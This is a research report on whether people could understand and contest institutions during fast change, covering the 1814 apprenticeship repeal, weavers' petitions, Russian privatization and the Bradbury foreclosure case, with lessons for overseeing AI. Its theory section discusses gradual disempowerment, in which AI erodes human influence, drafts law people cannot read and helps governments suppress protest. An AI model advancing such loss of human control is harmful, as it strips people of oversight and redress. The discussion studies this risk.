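# Can Citizens Still Understand Their Institutions When These Change Fast? Evidence from Industrialization, the Post-Soviet Transition and Financialization, and Lessons for Overseeing AI

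## What is being asked, and the three transitions in outline

Three transitions changed the rules under which people worked, bought food, borrowed and sought help, often within a single generation: industrialization in Britain (about 1780 to 1850), the end of communism in Russia and Eastern Europe after 1989, and the growth of finance from about 1980. Historians and social scientists have studied whether ordinary people could still understand and challenge the rules. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), which may change institutions even faster.

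Nicolle Bradbury, of Denmark, Maine, dealt with one of these changed institutions in 2009. She had bought a house in 2003 for $75,000, all of it borrowed from GMAC Mortgage, then lost her job and could not find the $474 a month, according to RealClearMarkets' *From a Maine House, a National Foreclosure Freeze* (2010). Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, went to court to foreclose, or take the house for the unpaid debt. Its case relied on a sworn statement by Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC, which still collected the payments. Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer volunteering for a legal aid group, picked up Bradbury's file more or less at random, distrusted Stephan's title of "limited signing officer", and won the right to question him under oath. Stephan signed about 8,000 documents a month, a little over a minute each in a normal working month,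 and did not read the sworn statements among them, according to Levy's (2011) dissent in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*.

The trial judge found that Fannie Mae had submitted the statement in bad faith, withdrew an earlier ruling against Bradbury and ordered the company to pay $23,779.36 of her legal costs. The judge then dismissed the case at Fannie Mae's request, which left the company free to sue again. Bradbury still had her house, though one of her lawyers admitted that she would have lost it long before if GMAC had followed the rules.

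### The question and its terms

In this report, an *institution* is a lasting set of rules, together with the bodies that apply them, that governs part of people's lives, such as a court, a labour market or a mortgage system. *Understanding* an institution means knowing the rules that apply to you, what causes the outcomes you face, and who is responsible for them. *Contestation* means challenging a decision or a rule through a channel that can change it, such as a petition, strike, vote, lawsuit, appeal or letter to an official who can overturn the decision. Complaining in a bread queue is not contestation, because it does not go through such a channel.

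A person can have one part of understanding and lack the rest. A borrower in Bradbury's position with no lawyer knows she is in trouble because she lost her job and stopped paying. She probably doesn't know the rule of evidence her case depends on, which requires whoever swears to the loan papers to have personal knowledge of them. She also lacks *attribution*, the ability to trace an outcome to the person, body or rule that produced it. However hard she tries, she cannot tell who is responsible for the loan, because the lender's own papers conflict. Levy pointed out that, if Stephan's statement was right, GMAC had passed the mortgage to Fannie Mae a month before GMAC, acting as its holder, agreed new terms with Bradbury.

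Cox was an *intermediary*, someone who understands an institution on others' behalf, as unions, newspapers, inspectors and auditors also do. In *Foreclosed Justice*, his written testimony to Congress, Cox (2010) estimated that when his volunteers or legal aid lawyers handled a case, judges refused lenders' requests for judgment without trial more than 75% of the time. He also told Congress that fewer than 6% of Maine homeowners who needed legal help could get it. Cox was an advocate, and his volunteers may have taken the stronger cases. Even so, his figures suggest that intermediaries helped borrowers, but that most borrowers had no access to one.

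The question is therefore whether fast change took away people's ability to understand their institutions, their ability to contest them, or both. These problems need different remedies. A clearer explanation is no use to people who have no way to contest a decision, and those who have a right of appeal can make little use of it if they cannot tell what went wrong.

People now ask this about AI because lenders, courts and government offices can hand decisions to systems that work faster than any official can read. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extensive delegation could gradually reduce human agency without any single disaster. This is close to the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each. They describe a gap that widens when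 AI capabilities grow faster than the ability of people and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them, though they concede that neither has an agreed measure and that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate. The usual answer to the worry is *human oversight*, meaning arrangements that let people follow, question, correct or stop what an automated system does. Bradbury's case shows the risk of relying on the form of such arrangements, because the law required a person to vouch for the papers and the person GMAC employed to do so did not read them.

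### Britain, about 1780 to 1850

Mill owners built factories one at a time, first for spinning and later for weaving, and nobody decided on the factory system as a whole. Work that families had done at home moved into factories run by employers. The change took about seventy years across the country and much less in particular trades.

Parliament did decide on the labour laws. A statute of 1563 had required magistrates to set wages, and anyone who practised the trades it covered to have served a seven-year apprenticeship. Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814. Serjeant Onslow, a lawyer and member of Parliament, asked permission to introduce the second repeal on 27 April, and the act is dated 18 July (UK Parliament, *Apprentices Act 1814*). In the April debate, recorded in Hansard, Peter Moore counted at least 300,000 signatures for the old law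 and no more than 2,000 against it. William Smith replied that canvassers had gone round the country telling workers their privileges were under attack, and that twice as many signatures would not have surprised him.

The signers lost in under three months. Some may have misjudged what the old law did for them, as Onslow believed. But the signers knew which law was at stake and which body could save it, and they used the channel they had. They seem to have failed more at contesting the change than at understanding it.

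The Poor Law, the system of public relief for the destitute, changed almost as quickly. Each parish had looked after its own poor. In 1832 the government appointed a royal commission, whose members visited more than 3,000 of some 15,000 parishes, according to UK Parliament's *Poor Law reform*. Parliament adopted all their main recommendations in August 1834. Three commissioners in London now supervised about 600 elected local boards, each with a workhouse, and able-bodied people were no longer to receive relief outside it. Bloy's *Introduction to the Poor Law Act* notes that the Act passed with very little discussion and that neither ministers nor Parliament directly controlled the new commission. In practice, most paupers never entered a workhouse, as The National Archives' *Workhouse Voices* explains, but the decision about a poor family's relief had moved from the parish to a board supervised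 from London.

### Russia, 1991 to 1996

Russia's leaders changed more, and in less time. In the autumn of 1991 the Russian parliament voted by more than 90% to give President Boris Yeltsin extra powers over economic reform for one year, which amounted to rule by decree, according to Milov (2024) in *The Transition Project*. On 3 December Yeltsin signed a decree that freed most prices as of 2 January 1992, except those of a few essentials such as sugar, salt, milk and some bread. Prices rose by 245% in January and by about 2,500% over the year, according to TASS's *Key facts about the '90s price liberalization in Russia* (2016).

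Clarke (1992), in *A nasty shock in Yeltsin's 'therapy'*, described the first morning at a food shop on Taganskaya Square in Moscow. The shop had plenty of bread. About fifty people were pushing and arguing, and the price signs were blank because the staff did not know what to charge. Eventually an order set the price of a loaf at 2 roubles 10, up from 60 kopecks two days earlier.

Between 1992 and 1994, the government privatized state firms by giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares. According to the American Security Project, 98% of citizens received one. In 1995, the government borrowed from a handful of banks against its stakes in some of the country's largest companies. It did not repay, and the stakes passed cheaply to the banks' owners and their associates. According to Milov, this scheme, known as loans-for-shares, originated in a closed circle around Yeltsin.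 In about four years, the group making the decisions had shrunk from a parliament to a few advisers, and the decisions had become harder for an outsider to trace.

### Finance, about 1980 to 2008

*Financialization* is the growing role of financial markets, firms and contracts in the economy, public bodies and households. No single decree started it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, described more than thirty years of deregulation and reliance on self-regulation, which the financial industry lobbied for and successive administrations and Congresses supported. One landmark was the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks, securities firms and insurers combine.

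Before securitization, a local bank typically kept the mortgages it made. Under securitization, the lender sells the loan, a financial firm pools it with thousands of others in a trust, and investors buy claims on the payments. A separate company, the servicer, collects the money and deals with the borrower. Cox told Congress that the contract creating such a trust is the size of a telephone book and that servicers routinely refused to produce it in court. He described a mediation in which GMAC had certified that it owned a loan that turned out to belong to Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's sister company.

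When the housing bubble burst, losses on these securities spread through firms that had borrowed heavily to hold them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the government rescued the insurer AIG. By the time the commission reported, in January 2011, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

The commission's members had staff, millions of pages of documents and more than 700 witnesses, but they could not agree on who was responsible for the crisis. The majority blamed, among others, regulators who had ample powers and did not use them. Three dissenting members rejected as too simplistic the idea that too little regulation had caused the crisis, RTTNews reported. The majority also found that the overseeing agencies had lacked "a clear grasp" of the system, so it would be odd to treat a borrower's confusion about the same system as the borrower's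 failing.

### The baseline

To claim that people lost their understanding of an institution, one has to know how well they understood it before it changed, because they may not have understood it then either.

By 1814 the English courts had interpreted the apprenticeship law so erratically that it covered fruiterers but not gardeners. Onslow, who recited these rulings, wanted the law repealed and had every reason to make it look absurd, but John Lockhart, who argued against a sweeping repeal, agreed with him about the rulings. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, adds that people had regarded the wage clauses as a dead letter before repeal. It also quotes an employer who told Parliament, some years earlier, that nine-tenths of the weavers then working would lose their jobs if anyone enforced the apprenticeship rule. He too had an interest in saying so, but if he was even half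 right, the statute would have been a poor guide to how the trade worked.

The old Poor Law was no clearer on paper. According to *In Their Own Write*, UKRI's public summary of a research project on paupers' letters, it gave most people a right to apply for help but no right to receive it, and practice could vary wildly from place to place. Yet the poor managed to use it. King, in *The English Pauper Letter, 1790-1830s*, found that they sent officials and magistrates letters that made sophisticated claims. After 1834 they also wrote to London, once they realised that the new commission was supposed to stop local officials from breaking the rules. In one respect, the reform may have made it easier for these writers to contest decisions, because they now had a national authority to complain to.

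In Russia, the gap in people's knowledge seems to have moved from the availability of goods to their prices. Koen and Phillips (1992), in *Price Liberalization in Russia*, wrote of "decades of near-fixity" in prices, so a Soviet shopper could know the price of a loaf for years, but not whether the shop would have what the family needed. By 1991 even ration cards did not guarantee it. After January 1992 the goods came back and prices became unpredictable. Calling this simply a loss of understanding would leave out that people could better predict whether goods would be available.

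At least one witness, Cox, saw American mortgages in both periods. He handled foreclosures for banks in the 1980s and 1990s and believed he had never lost a request for judgment without trial, because he prepared the papers honestly. This is one man's memory of his own work, and it is evidence about whether the records were reliable, but not about whether borrowers understood their loans any better then.

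### Hardship, exclusion and the choice of cases

In each of these transitions, rapid change coincided with other conditions that could limit public understanding. In Russia, living standards plummeted, most people were preoccupied with survival, and voters did not elect a new parliament until December 1993. In a survey that year, people who could not explain privatization would have given the same answer whether they found the pace bewildering, had no time to think about it, or saw no point in learning about something on which nobody had asked their opinion.

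Hardship may also have caused the speed of the reforms. Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led them, had planned to free prices in mid-1992 but did so earlier because his team feared hunger. Grigory Yavlinsky, a rival reformer, later called that threat far-fetched. According to TASS, prices rose after liberalization by 33% in Hungary, 54% in Czechoslovakia, 249% in Poland and 2,500% in Russia. If citizens of the countries with milder inflation were just as confused about their institutions as Russians were, hardship would be a weaker explanation for the confusion. This comparison helps only a little, because the countries also differed in their politics and so it cannot isolate the effect of speed.

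In Britain, too, the factors are hard to separate. Parliament passed the 1814 repeal as the war with Napoleon was ending, and Onslow himself told the House that half the workers on one kind of musket in Birmingham had already lost their jobs. Few working men could vote, and some of those who could had qualified through a seven-year apprenticeship. This was one reason members worried about the bill, although Onslow had included a clause to protect the privileges of the chartered towns.

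Scholars study these three transitions because they were turbulent, which creates another problem that better data on them would not fix. Fast changes that people adapt to easily leave behind few petitions, riots or commissions of inquiry. Sweden switched its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night in 1967, after a long publicity campaign, and drivers coped. Researchers can use the turbulent cases to learn how understanding breaks down and who loses access to a channel first, but not to estimate how often fast change has that effect.

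The same bias affects the evidence within each case. We know about Bradbury because a lawyer happened to pick up her file. Cox estimates that nobody opposed the lender in about 94% of Maine foreclosures, and we mostly don't know what those borrowers understood.

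## Theories of why citizens fall behind their institutions, and whether it matters

Most of the Maine homeowners who never answered the lender may simply have had no money, no lawyer or little hope of winning. Writers on democracy have long suspected a more general problem, that modern institutions outgrow citizens' ability to understand them. Some blame the distance between a decision and the people it affects, while others blame the speed of change or the complexity of government. A few doubt that ignorance does citizens much harm.

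### Causes out of sight

In a village where the miller, the baker and the magistrate are neighbours, people can explain most of what happens to them by what somebody nearby chose to do. If bread costs more, the baker raised the price. Railways and national markets weaken that kind of explanation. The baker still sets the price, but his choice explains very little, because he is now reacting to a grain merchant, who is reacting to a harvest or a bank failure a thousand miles away.

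The historian Thomas Haskell attributed the rise of social science in nineteenth-century America to this process. As people came to depend more on strangers, he argued, the causes of events moved further from what anyone could see, and the public turned to professionals who said they could trace them. The book distributor Woodslane describes Haskell's *The Emergence of Professional Social Science* as an account of how explanations based on individuals' conscious choices lost influence. The book centers on the American Social Science Association, an early society for the scientific study of humanity, so it is better evidence of how educated people changed their explanations than of what farmers or mill hands believed.

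One could test the argument by counting the people and firms between a decision and the person it affects. The more there are, the less often people should be able to name who is responsible, even if nothing has changed for years. An English pauper refused relief by the parish overseer should be able to say who was responsible, but an American whose lender had sold her loan into a trust should often be unable to.

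In *The Phantom Public*, the American journalist Lippmann (1925) compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row. The citizen knows from taxes and regulations that public affairs affect him, but he does not know for certain what is going on or who is doing it. Lippmann, whose job was to follow public affairs, admitted that he could not keep up either and said he had never met anyone who could, including presidents.

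He thought the usual remedies were hopeless. Schools could not prepare children for the problems of the day, because the problems changed faster than teachers could learn them. One civics textbook he read covered twelve city problems in eleven pages, without explaining how someone with a job and a family could follow them all. He thought publishing more information would not help much either. The railways published their accounts, but hardly anyone read them except some executives, bankers, regulators and shippers' agents.

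Lippmann concluded that the public should stop trying to judge questions on their merits. In his view, insiders make the decisions because they can understand them, and outsiders can only back one group of insiders against another. He thought outsiders could do this sensibly if they had a simple test they could apply from outside, chiefly whether officials were following a settled rule or doing as they pleased, and that they should stay out if they had no such test.

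His figures are weaker than his argument. Turnout in presidential elections fell from about 81% of eligible voters in 1896 to 52% in 1920, and about a quarter of the non-voters whom researchers interviewed after Chicago's 1923 mayoral election said they were simply not interested. But the number of eligible voters had tripled since 1896, partly because women had won the vote, so the two percentages describe different electorates. Turnout is also a poor measure of understanding, because people can understand an election and stay at home, or vote without understanding it.

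The philosopher John Dewey replied in a series of lectures in 1926. He agreed that people felt the effects of distant decisions without being able to trace them to their source, and he doubted that one voter in a thousand read the tariff schedules. He accepted most of the diagnosis but disagreed about what to do. Dewey defined a public as the people seriously affected by what others do among themselves. He thought a public could organize once its members discovered that they shared a problem and found its source, which would take investigation, publication and a lot of discussion, much of it local. Experts could supply facts, but they would depend on the people affected to tell them how a policy was harming them. Dewey was vague about how this would work in a country of more than a hundred million people.

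An experiment could test Lippmann's view against Dewey's. Researchers would give some people more information about a distant institution, and give others the means to meet, compare their cases and question officials. Lippmann would expect neither group to get much better at judging the merits of an issue, while Dewey would expect the people who met to work out who was responsible. Trade unions and borrowers' associations give their members similar means, so if Dewey is right, members should trace the causes of their troubles further back than equally educated non-members do.

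### Slow deliberation and fast change

Distance would cause trouble even if institutions never changed. Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist, and William Scheuerman, an American political theorist, are more concerned with the time that citizens and parliaments need to respond to change. People have to notice a problem, form groups, hear objections, agree on a text and vote on it. Faster machines shorten these steps only a little, and Rosa thinks the steps take longer as societies become more varied and their members share fewer assumptions. If markets and technology keep speeding up, parliaments end up debating situations that no longer exist, and they can either legislate late or hand decisions to someone who can act faster.

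According to Scheuerman, when events keep requiring immediate decisions, power usually moves to the executive. In the traditional division of powers, parliaments make rules for the future, courts judge what happened in the past, and presidents and ministers act in the present. Russia in 1991 fits Scheuerman's account closely, since its parliament let Yeltsin reform the economy by decree.

Britain fits less well. The factory system spread slowly enough for any parliament to debate it, and it was Parliament that moved quickly when it repealed the apprenticeship rules. More time did not guarantee a better debate either, since Parliament barely discussed the new Poor Law after a two-year inquiry. Who controls the timetable may matter as much as the speed of change.

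If citizens fall behind because institutions change too fast, they should catch up once the rules stop changing, even if nobody simplifies them. Russians, for example, should have understood share ownership better several years after privatization than during it. If they did not, something other than speed prevented them, such as the complexity of the new arrangements or the fact that nobody wanted their opinion.

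### More capable government, harder to check

Rules can be very hard to understand even when they haven't changed for decades. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) uses *scrutability* to mean how easily the people who must oversee or contest government action can understand it. He distinguishes decisional scrutability, which is outsiders' ability to follow the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision, from responsibility scrutability, which is their ability to tell which official or body made it.

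People can know who is responsible for an institution without understanding its work. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court struck down the legal protection that had kept presidents from freely dismissing the heads of an independent agency, the Federal Trade Commission. The majority argued that voters would now know whom to blame. They may, but knowing that the president answers for a regulator doesn't help them follow the economics behind its decisions.

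Caputo argues that American government has been stuck since 1887 in a "capability-accountability trap". A new technology creates a problem that judges and legislators cannot handle, so Congress sets up an expert agency. The agency's work is then too technical for judges, legislators or the public to check. Congress and the courts respond by making the agency keep records, give reasons and publish information. Judges can then check whether the agency followed the procedure, though usually not whether it reached the right answer. The cycle repeats when another technology arrives.

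In 1871 a train hit another standing at Revere station, near Boston, and killed 29 passengers. Investigators found that the railway company had broken no law. The American rail network grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and neither state legislatures nor courts could work out what a "reasonable" freight charge was on a given line. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to deal with such questions. The Supreme Court at first ruled that the commission had no power to set rates, so Congress explicitly granted it that power. By 1913 the Court had settled on reviewing the commission's evidence and procedures but not its conclusions.

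During the Depression of the 1930s, Congress and President Franklin Roosevelt created agencies that dealt with whole populations. The Social Security Administration used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months. A farmer could read the crop quota the government set for him, but he could not easily challenge the statistical model behind it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave people like him standard procedures and a right to go to court.

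Environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s then required agencies to decide how much lead in the air was dangerous or how a pollutant would spread, and the agencies used computer models to do so. Courts began asking agencies for fuller records and reasons. Even so, during the Supreme Court's 1984 deliberations on *Chevron*, an air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

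Congress and the courts mostly kept the old procedures when they added new ones, and according to Caputo the accumulated procedures have themselves become a burden. His example is the recent revision of the national limit on PM2.5 (airborne particles at most 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across). The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

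These documents are supposed to help outsiders understand the decision, but agencies write them with judges in mind, because a company that intends to sue will look for any objection the agency failed to answer. Agency lawyers study the detailed submissions from industry and pay much less attention to form letters, even a million of them. A construction company ready to sue has a seat at the table, as Caputo puts it, unlike the children with asthma who will breathe the air.

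The example shows that the process is heavy, but not how much of the three years was due to procedure. Weighing the medical evidence on fine particles would take time under any rules. Caputo also acknowledges that he concentrates on technology and leaves out much of the politics, some of which counts against his theory. Farmers, for example, successfully contested the railways despite understanding them only partly. Few could have calculated a fair rate for a given line, but they knew that they were paying more than other shippers, and after decades of campaigning they got Congress to regulate the railways.

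Caputo hopes that AI can make government easier to understand, provided that agencies document and audit the systems they use. If his account of the past is right, each new duty to keep records and give reasons should help lawyers and trade associations challenge decisions, but help everyone else less and less. A researcher could test this separately by comparing who objected, and whose objections changed the outcome, before and after such a reform. The English paupers who wrote to London after 1834 look like a counterexample, since they had no legal training.

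### Whether people can manage without understanding

Citizens may have good reason not to keep up with their institutions. The economist Anthony Downs argued in the 1950s that learning about politics is not worth the effort for most voters. A voter's expected benefit from choosing well is the value to her of the right result, multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election. If the right result is worth $1,000 to her and she has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit is a tenth of a cent, too little to justify reading even one page of a manifesto. This *rational ignorance* does not require institutions to be distant, fast-changing or complex, so we should expect it even where they have never changed.

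Rational ignorance is a good explanation of why voters know little about banking regulation, but a poor one of why borrowers do not know who owns their loans. A borrower decides for herself whether to sign, so if a better loan would save her $1,000, whether she saves it depends on her own choice. If she still does not understand the contract, either finding out what it means is very hard or she does not know that she needs to.

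Ignorant voters also do not necessarily choose badly. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied this in California, where the November 1988 ballot included five competing measures on insurance. They were long and technical, and the insurance industry, trial lawyers and consumer activists backed different ones. Lupia surveyed voters about how they had voted, how much they knew about the measures' contents, and whether they knew which side the insurance industry was on. Those who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position voted much like the well-informed, while those who knew neither voted differently.

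These voters used the industry's position as a *shortcut*, a cue that lets a poorly informed person choose as an informed one would. Someone who wants cheaper car insurance and hears that insurers are paying for a measure can guess that it will not cut her premium. Lippmann had similarly remarked that we do well enough with doctors although we are ignorant of medicine.

Lupia's result comes from a survey, so the voters who knew where the insurers stood may have differed in other ways from those who did not, for instance by following the news more closely. Lupia also measures other voters against the well-informed, so if the well-informed misjudged what a measure would do, the people who voted like them made the same mistake.

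California in 1988 also suited shortcuts unusually well. The insurers had an obvious interest, they took sides in public, and voters had years of experience with them. In other circumstances shortcuts can fail:

- The interested parties may keep quiet. Russians could hardly take a cue from the bankers' position on loans-for-shares, which insiders arranged in private.
- Somebody may send a false cue. If William Smith was right about the canvassers of 1814, some workers may have signed because of a misleading account of the repeal.
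- A cue may lose its meaning while it looks the same. Judges in foreclosure cases relied on sworn statements so that they did not have to check the loan records themselves. This was reasonable as long as the people who signed had read the records. When GMAC's employee signed without reading, as in Bradbury's case, his signature told a judge almost nothing.

Fast change could do much of its damage in this third way, because people learn from experience which cues to trust, and a new institution can make that experience useless without anyone noticing. So on long-running disputes, uninformed people who know the cues should choose much as informed people do. Their choices should diverge when an institution is new, then converge as interest groups make their positions known. If the gap lasts for many years, shortcuts are a weaker defence than Lupia's findings on voters suggest.

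### When institutions need people less

The theories so far concern what people know, while *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with why those who run institutions take any notice of people. It distinguishes the influence people exert deliberately, when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, from the influence they have because others need them. A government that wants taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep its population reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever its leaders would prefer.

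AI could remove the second kind of influence by doing the work people now do. This would also weaken the first, since a strike is less of a threat when nobody needs the strikers' labor. It could happen without anyone planning it, because firms and governments that insist on keeping people in charge would lose ground to competitors that do not. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to resist losing it in another, for example when companies that have replaced their workers spend the profits on lobbying against regulation. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to influence anything important, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

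Their present-day comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income, need little tax from their citizens, and can pay to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people have already won can survive when the government needs their taxes less.

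Being needed also gives people little say over any particular law. Parliament repealed the apprenticeship rules in 1814 even though it depended on working people to make the country's goods and fight its wars. If the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe works at all, it works over generations, so it is hard to see in the records of a single reform.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect the law to become harder to understand. Politicians might begin by asking AI systems what to legislate and how to word it. If AI systems later did most of the drafting and interpreting, they might produce rules that suited machines better than human readers, and people could need AI just to find out what the law required of them. Many people already need a lawyer for that, but the lawyer can read the statute, just as Thomas Cox could find what was wrong with GMAC's papers. Kulveit and colleagues fear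 that people might eventually have no human expert who could do this for them. They present this as a possibility and cite no country where it has happened.

Their central claim can be tested now. If it is right, a government that comes to need fewer taxpayers, soldiers or clerks should become less responsive to the public, even if people keep the same voting rights and know as much as before.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in this account hardly react, and that every feedback in it makes matters worse. People have resisted such changes before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters won attention in 2023 when their union demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now threatened by AI are skilled professionals,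 who may be better placed to organize than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which would make a single worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely.

People can resist without understanding much. Jedlička notes that when a company lays off staff, whether AI was really the reason matters less than whom the public holds responsible. This helps his argument, because it means resistance can start early. But an angry public may also blame the wrong company or rule and leave the real cause unaddressed.

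Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and he uses them as an analogy, not a forecast. Another difficulty is that employers still needed at least a good many of their weavers, labourers and screenwriters, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a time when employers will not. They also think that governments could use AI to detect and stop protests before they grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will organize while withholding their work still gives them leverage. Disputes over AI in different trades could show who is closer to the truth. Strikers winning concessions even where their employer could replace them with AI would support Jedlička's case, while winning only where the employer still needs them would support Kulveit and colleagues' concern.

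Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi see less of a break with the past. They regard AI as the latest stage of the great upheaval that began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they describe AI as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganizing relations among people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote the text the model learned from, although it feels like dealing with a machine. An expert with the right access to the model and its training text can trace an answer back to particular sources, but an ordinary user cannot, and is in much the same position as a borrower who does not know who holds her loan.

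If they are right, then what happened in British mill towns, Russian factories and the American mortgage market is good evidence about AI. We would expect people to be confused at first and then get help from new intermediaries, as industrial workers did from unions and factory inspectors. The weak point in the comparison is that people staff a bureaucracy. A clerk can bend a rule for a family in trouble, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI takes over these jobs, the written rules and the right of appeal may stay the same while nobody is left to make an exception. Researchers could check this in government offices that have already replaced clerks with automated decisions, by comparing how often people with similar complaints got a wrong decision reversed before and after the change.

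## What petitions, inquiries and the workers' press show about industrial Britain

British handloom weavers petitioned Parliament for about thirty years while their trade collapsed. They wove cloth at home for manufacturers, who paid them by the piece and usually supplied the yarn. In the 1830s, estimates of their number by members of Parliament ranged from 500,000 to 800,000. If industrial workers were confused at first and learned later from unions, newspapers and inspectors, the weavers' petitions and testimony should show that change.

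### What the weavers asked for

According to an account that reached a parliamentary committee in 1834, reprinted in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, a German history of English society, Belfast weavers agreed prices with their employers after a strike in 1792. Until 1809, a weaver could work out what he was owed from the fabric and the reed, the comb that spaces the threads on a loom. Then small manufacturers entered the trade and undercut each other. One of them, named Johnson, cut wages from 1811 to 1814. His house was blown up, two weavers were hanged for it, and from then on every manufacturer paid what he liked. The account's writers wanted a wage law and may have remembered the earlier period as more orderly than it was. But if they were even roughly right, the weavers had lost the first part of understanding, knowledge of the rules, because no shared rule for setting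 pay remained.

England's cotton weavers petitioned the House of Commons in 1808, and *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* also reprints their petition. Their pay had fallen by nearly half, in many cases to no more than 9 shillings a week. They blamed this on competition among the masters, who paid different prices for the same goods, and said they had noticed no fall in demand. They asked Parliament to set uniform prices and adjust them from time to time.

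The weavers' explanations kept up with the changes in their trade. The petitioners did not mention machines, and they were probably right not to. In 1813 Lancashire still had only 2,400 power looms, against 200,000 handlooms, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*. By 1823 power looms had spread, and Hansard records that the weavers of Stockport did complain of machinery.

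The weavers' account of demand was weaker. When George Rose, a minister, proposed a minimum wage on 19 May 1808, Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, told the Commons that the closing of foreign markets had caused the distress. Alexander Baring blamed the government's wartime restrictions on trade. Davies Giddy thought that high wages had earlier drawn too many people into weaving. A weaver could see how much work his warehouse gave out, but not what customers abroad were buying. Closed markets would also have made the masters undercut each other, so the weavers may have correctly identified undercutting as the immediate cause of their distress but missed the market closures behind it.

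Rose told the House that he was acting on the wishes of the weavers and their employers but was not convinced himself. He withdrew the proposal the same day. The Chancellor of the Exchequer thought it better for the weavers to be disappointed after a debate than without one (Hansard). When Lancashire's weavers petitioned again in February 1809, Giddy said he opposed them out of "lenity", because the sooner they gave up hope, the less time and money they would waste. The Commons left the petition on the table, which meant doing nothing (Hansard). In 1811 a committee turned down further petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley, ruling that Parliament could not interfere with "the perfect liberty of every individual to dispose of his time" (Hansard).

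In 1812, after four years of campaigning, the weavers discovered that the law already provided what they had been asking for. The statute of 1563 required magistrates to set wages, so the weavers applied to the magistrates. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, this only brought the subject back to Parliament, which repealed the wage clauses the next year. Rose does not seem to have had the statute in mind either. In 1809 he suggested letting magistrates regulate the weavers' pay, as they did in the silk trade, as if this would be new for cotton.

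The framework knitters of the Midlands, who made stockings, both petitioned and broke machines. In 1811 and 1812 some of them, the Luddites, smashed knitting frames at night, often those of employers who cut prices or made shoddy goods. Knitters had used these frames for two centuries. During the same campaign, a knitters' committee under Gravener Henson collected signatures and lobbied in London for a law against price-cutting and shoddy goods. The Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. We cannot tell how many men both signed petitions and smashed frames, because frame-breaking carried the death penalty from that year and men had good reason not to record it. But the petitioners and the frame-breakers shared many complaints, so the smashing is poor evidence that the knitters misunderstood their trade.

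By 1826 the weavers of east Lancashire had struck twice and petitioned repeatedly. That April, during a slump, crowds spent four days destroying power looms and tried to leave other property alone. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* presents the destruction as a message to a government that had ignored every earlier approach. The crowds' selectivity makes this plausible, but breaking power looms could also have protected hand weavers' work.

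### A weaver's sum and a failed bill

John Maxwell, member for Lanarkshire, asked the Commons in May 1834 for a committee on the weavers' distress. According to his petitioners, any one manufacturer could reduce wages, and all the others had to follow. He could then sell his cloth for less, so his rivals had to cut their own rates or lose customers, even if they would have preferred to keep paying more. Maxwell described a case in which the price for weaving an ell of cloth (a little over a yard) fell from 7 pence to 3½ in ten or twelve days. Sales fell too, because buyers could not tell how much further prices would drop. According to Hansard, the government opposed a committee and fewer than fifty members were present, so the debate was put off.

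Some employers wanted a legal minimum wage because they could afford to pay more only if their rivals had to do the same. Hansard records that 45 manufacturers in Bolton petitioned for an inquiry in 1834, as did 10,000 other people and the local magistrates and clergy.

The Commons eventually appointed the committee, which took evidence in 1834 and 1835. When Maxwell introduced a wage bill on 28 July 1835, he cited the testimony of one of its witnesses, whom he called a very intelligent weaver. In 1797 the weaver had earned 26 to 27 shillings a week, which bought 281 pounds of flour. In 1834 he earned 5 shillings and 6 pence, which bought 81 pounds, although he worked two hours longer each day.

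At 12 pence to the shilling, the weaver's wage had fallen by about 79% and the flour it bought by about 71%. The second fall is smaller because flour was cheaper in 1834. The weights in Hansard look wrong, however. They imply that flour cost little more than a penny a pound in 1797. Figures for Bolton, which Schulze-Gaevernitz took from the same committee's evidence, imply about three times that price:

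| | Weekly wage | Flour it bought | Implied price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver in Hansard, 1797 | 26s to 27s | 281 lb | 1.1d |
| Weaver in Hansard, 1834 | 5s 6d | 81 lb | 0.8d |
| Bolton weavers, 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 100 lb | 3.2d |
| Bolton weavers, 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 38 lb | 2.0d |

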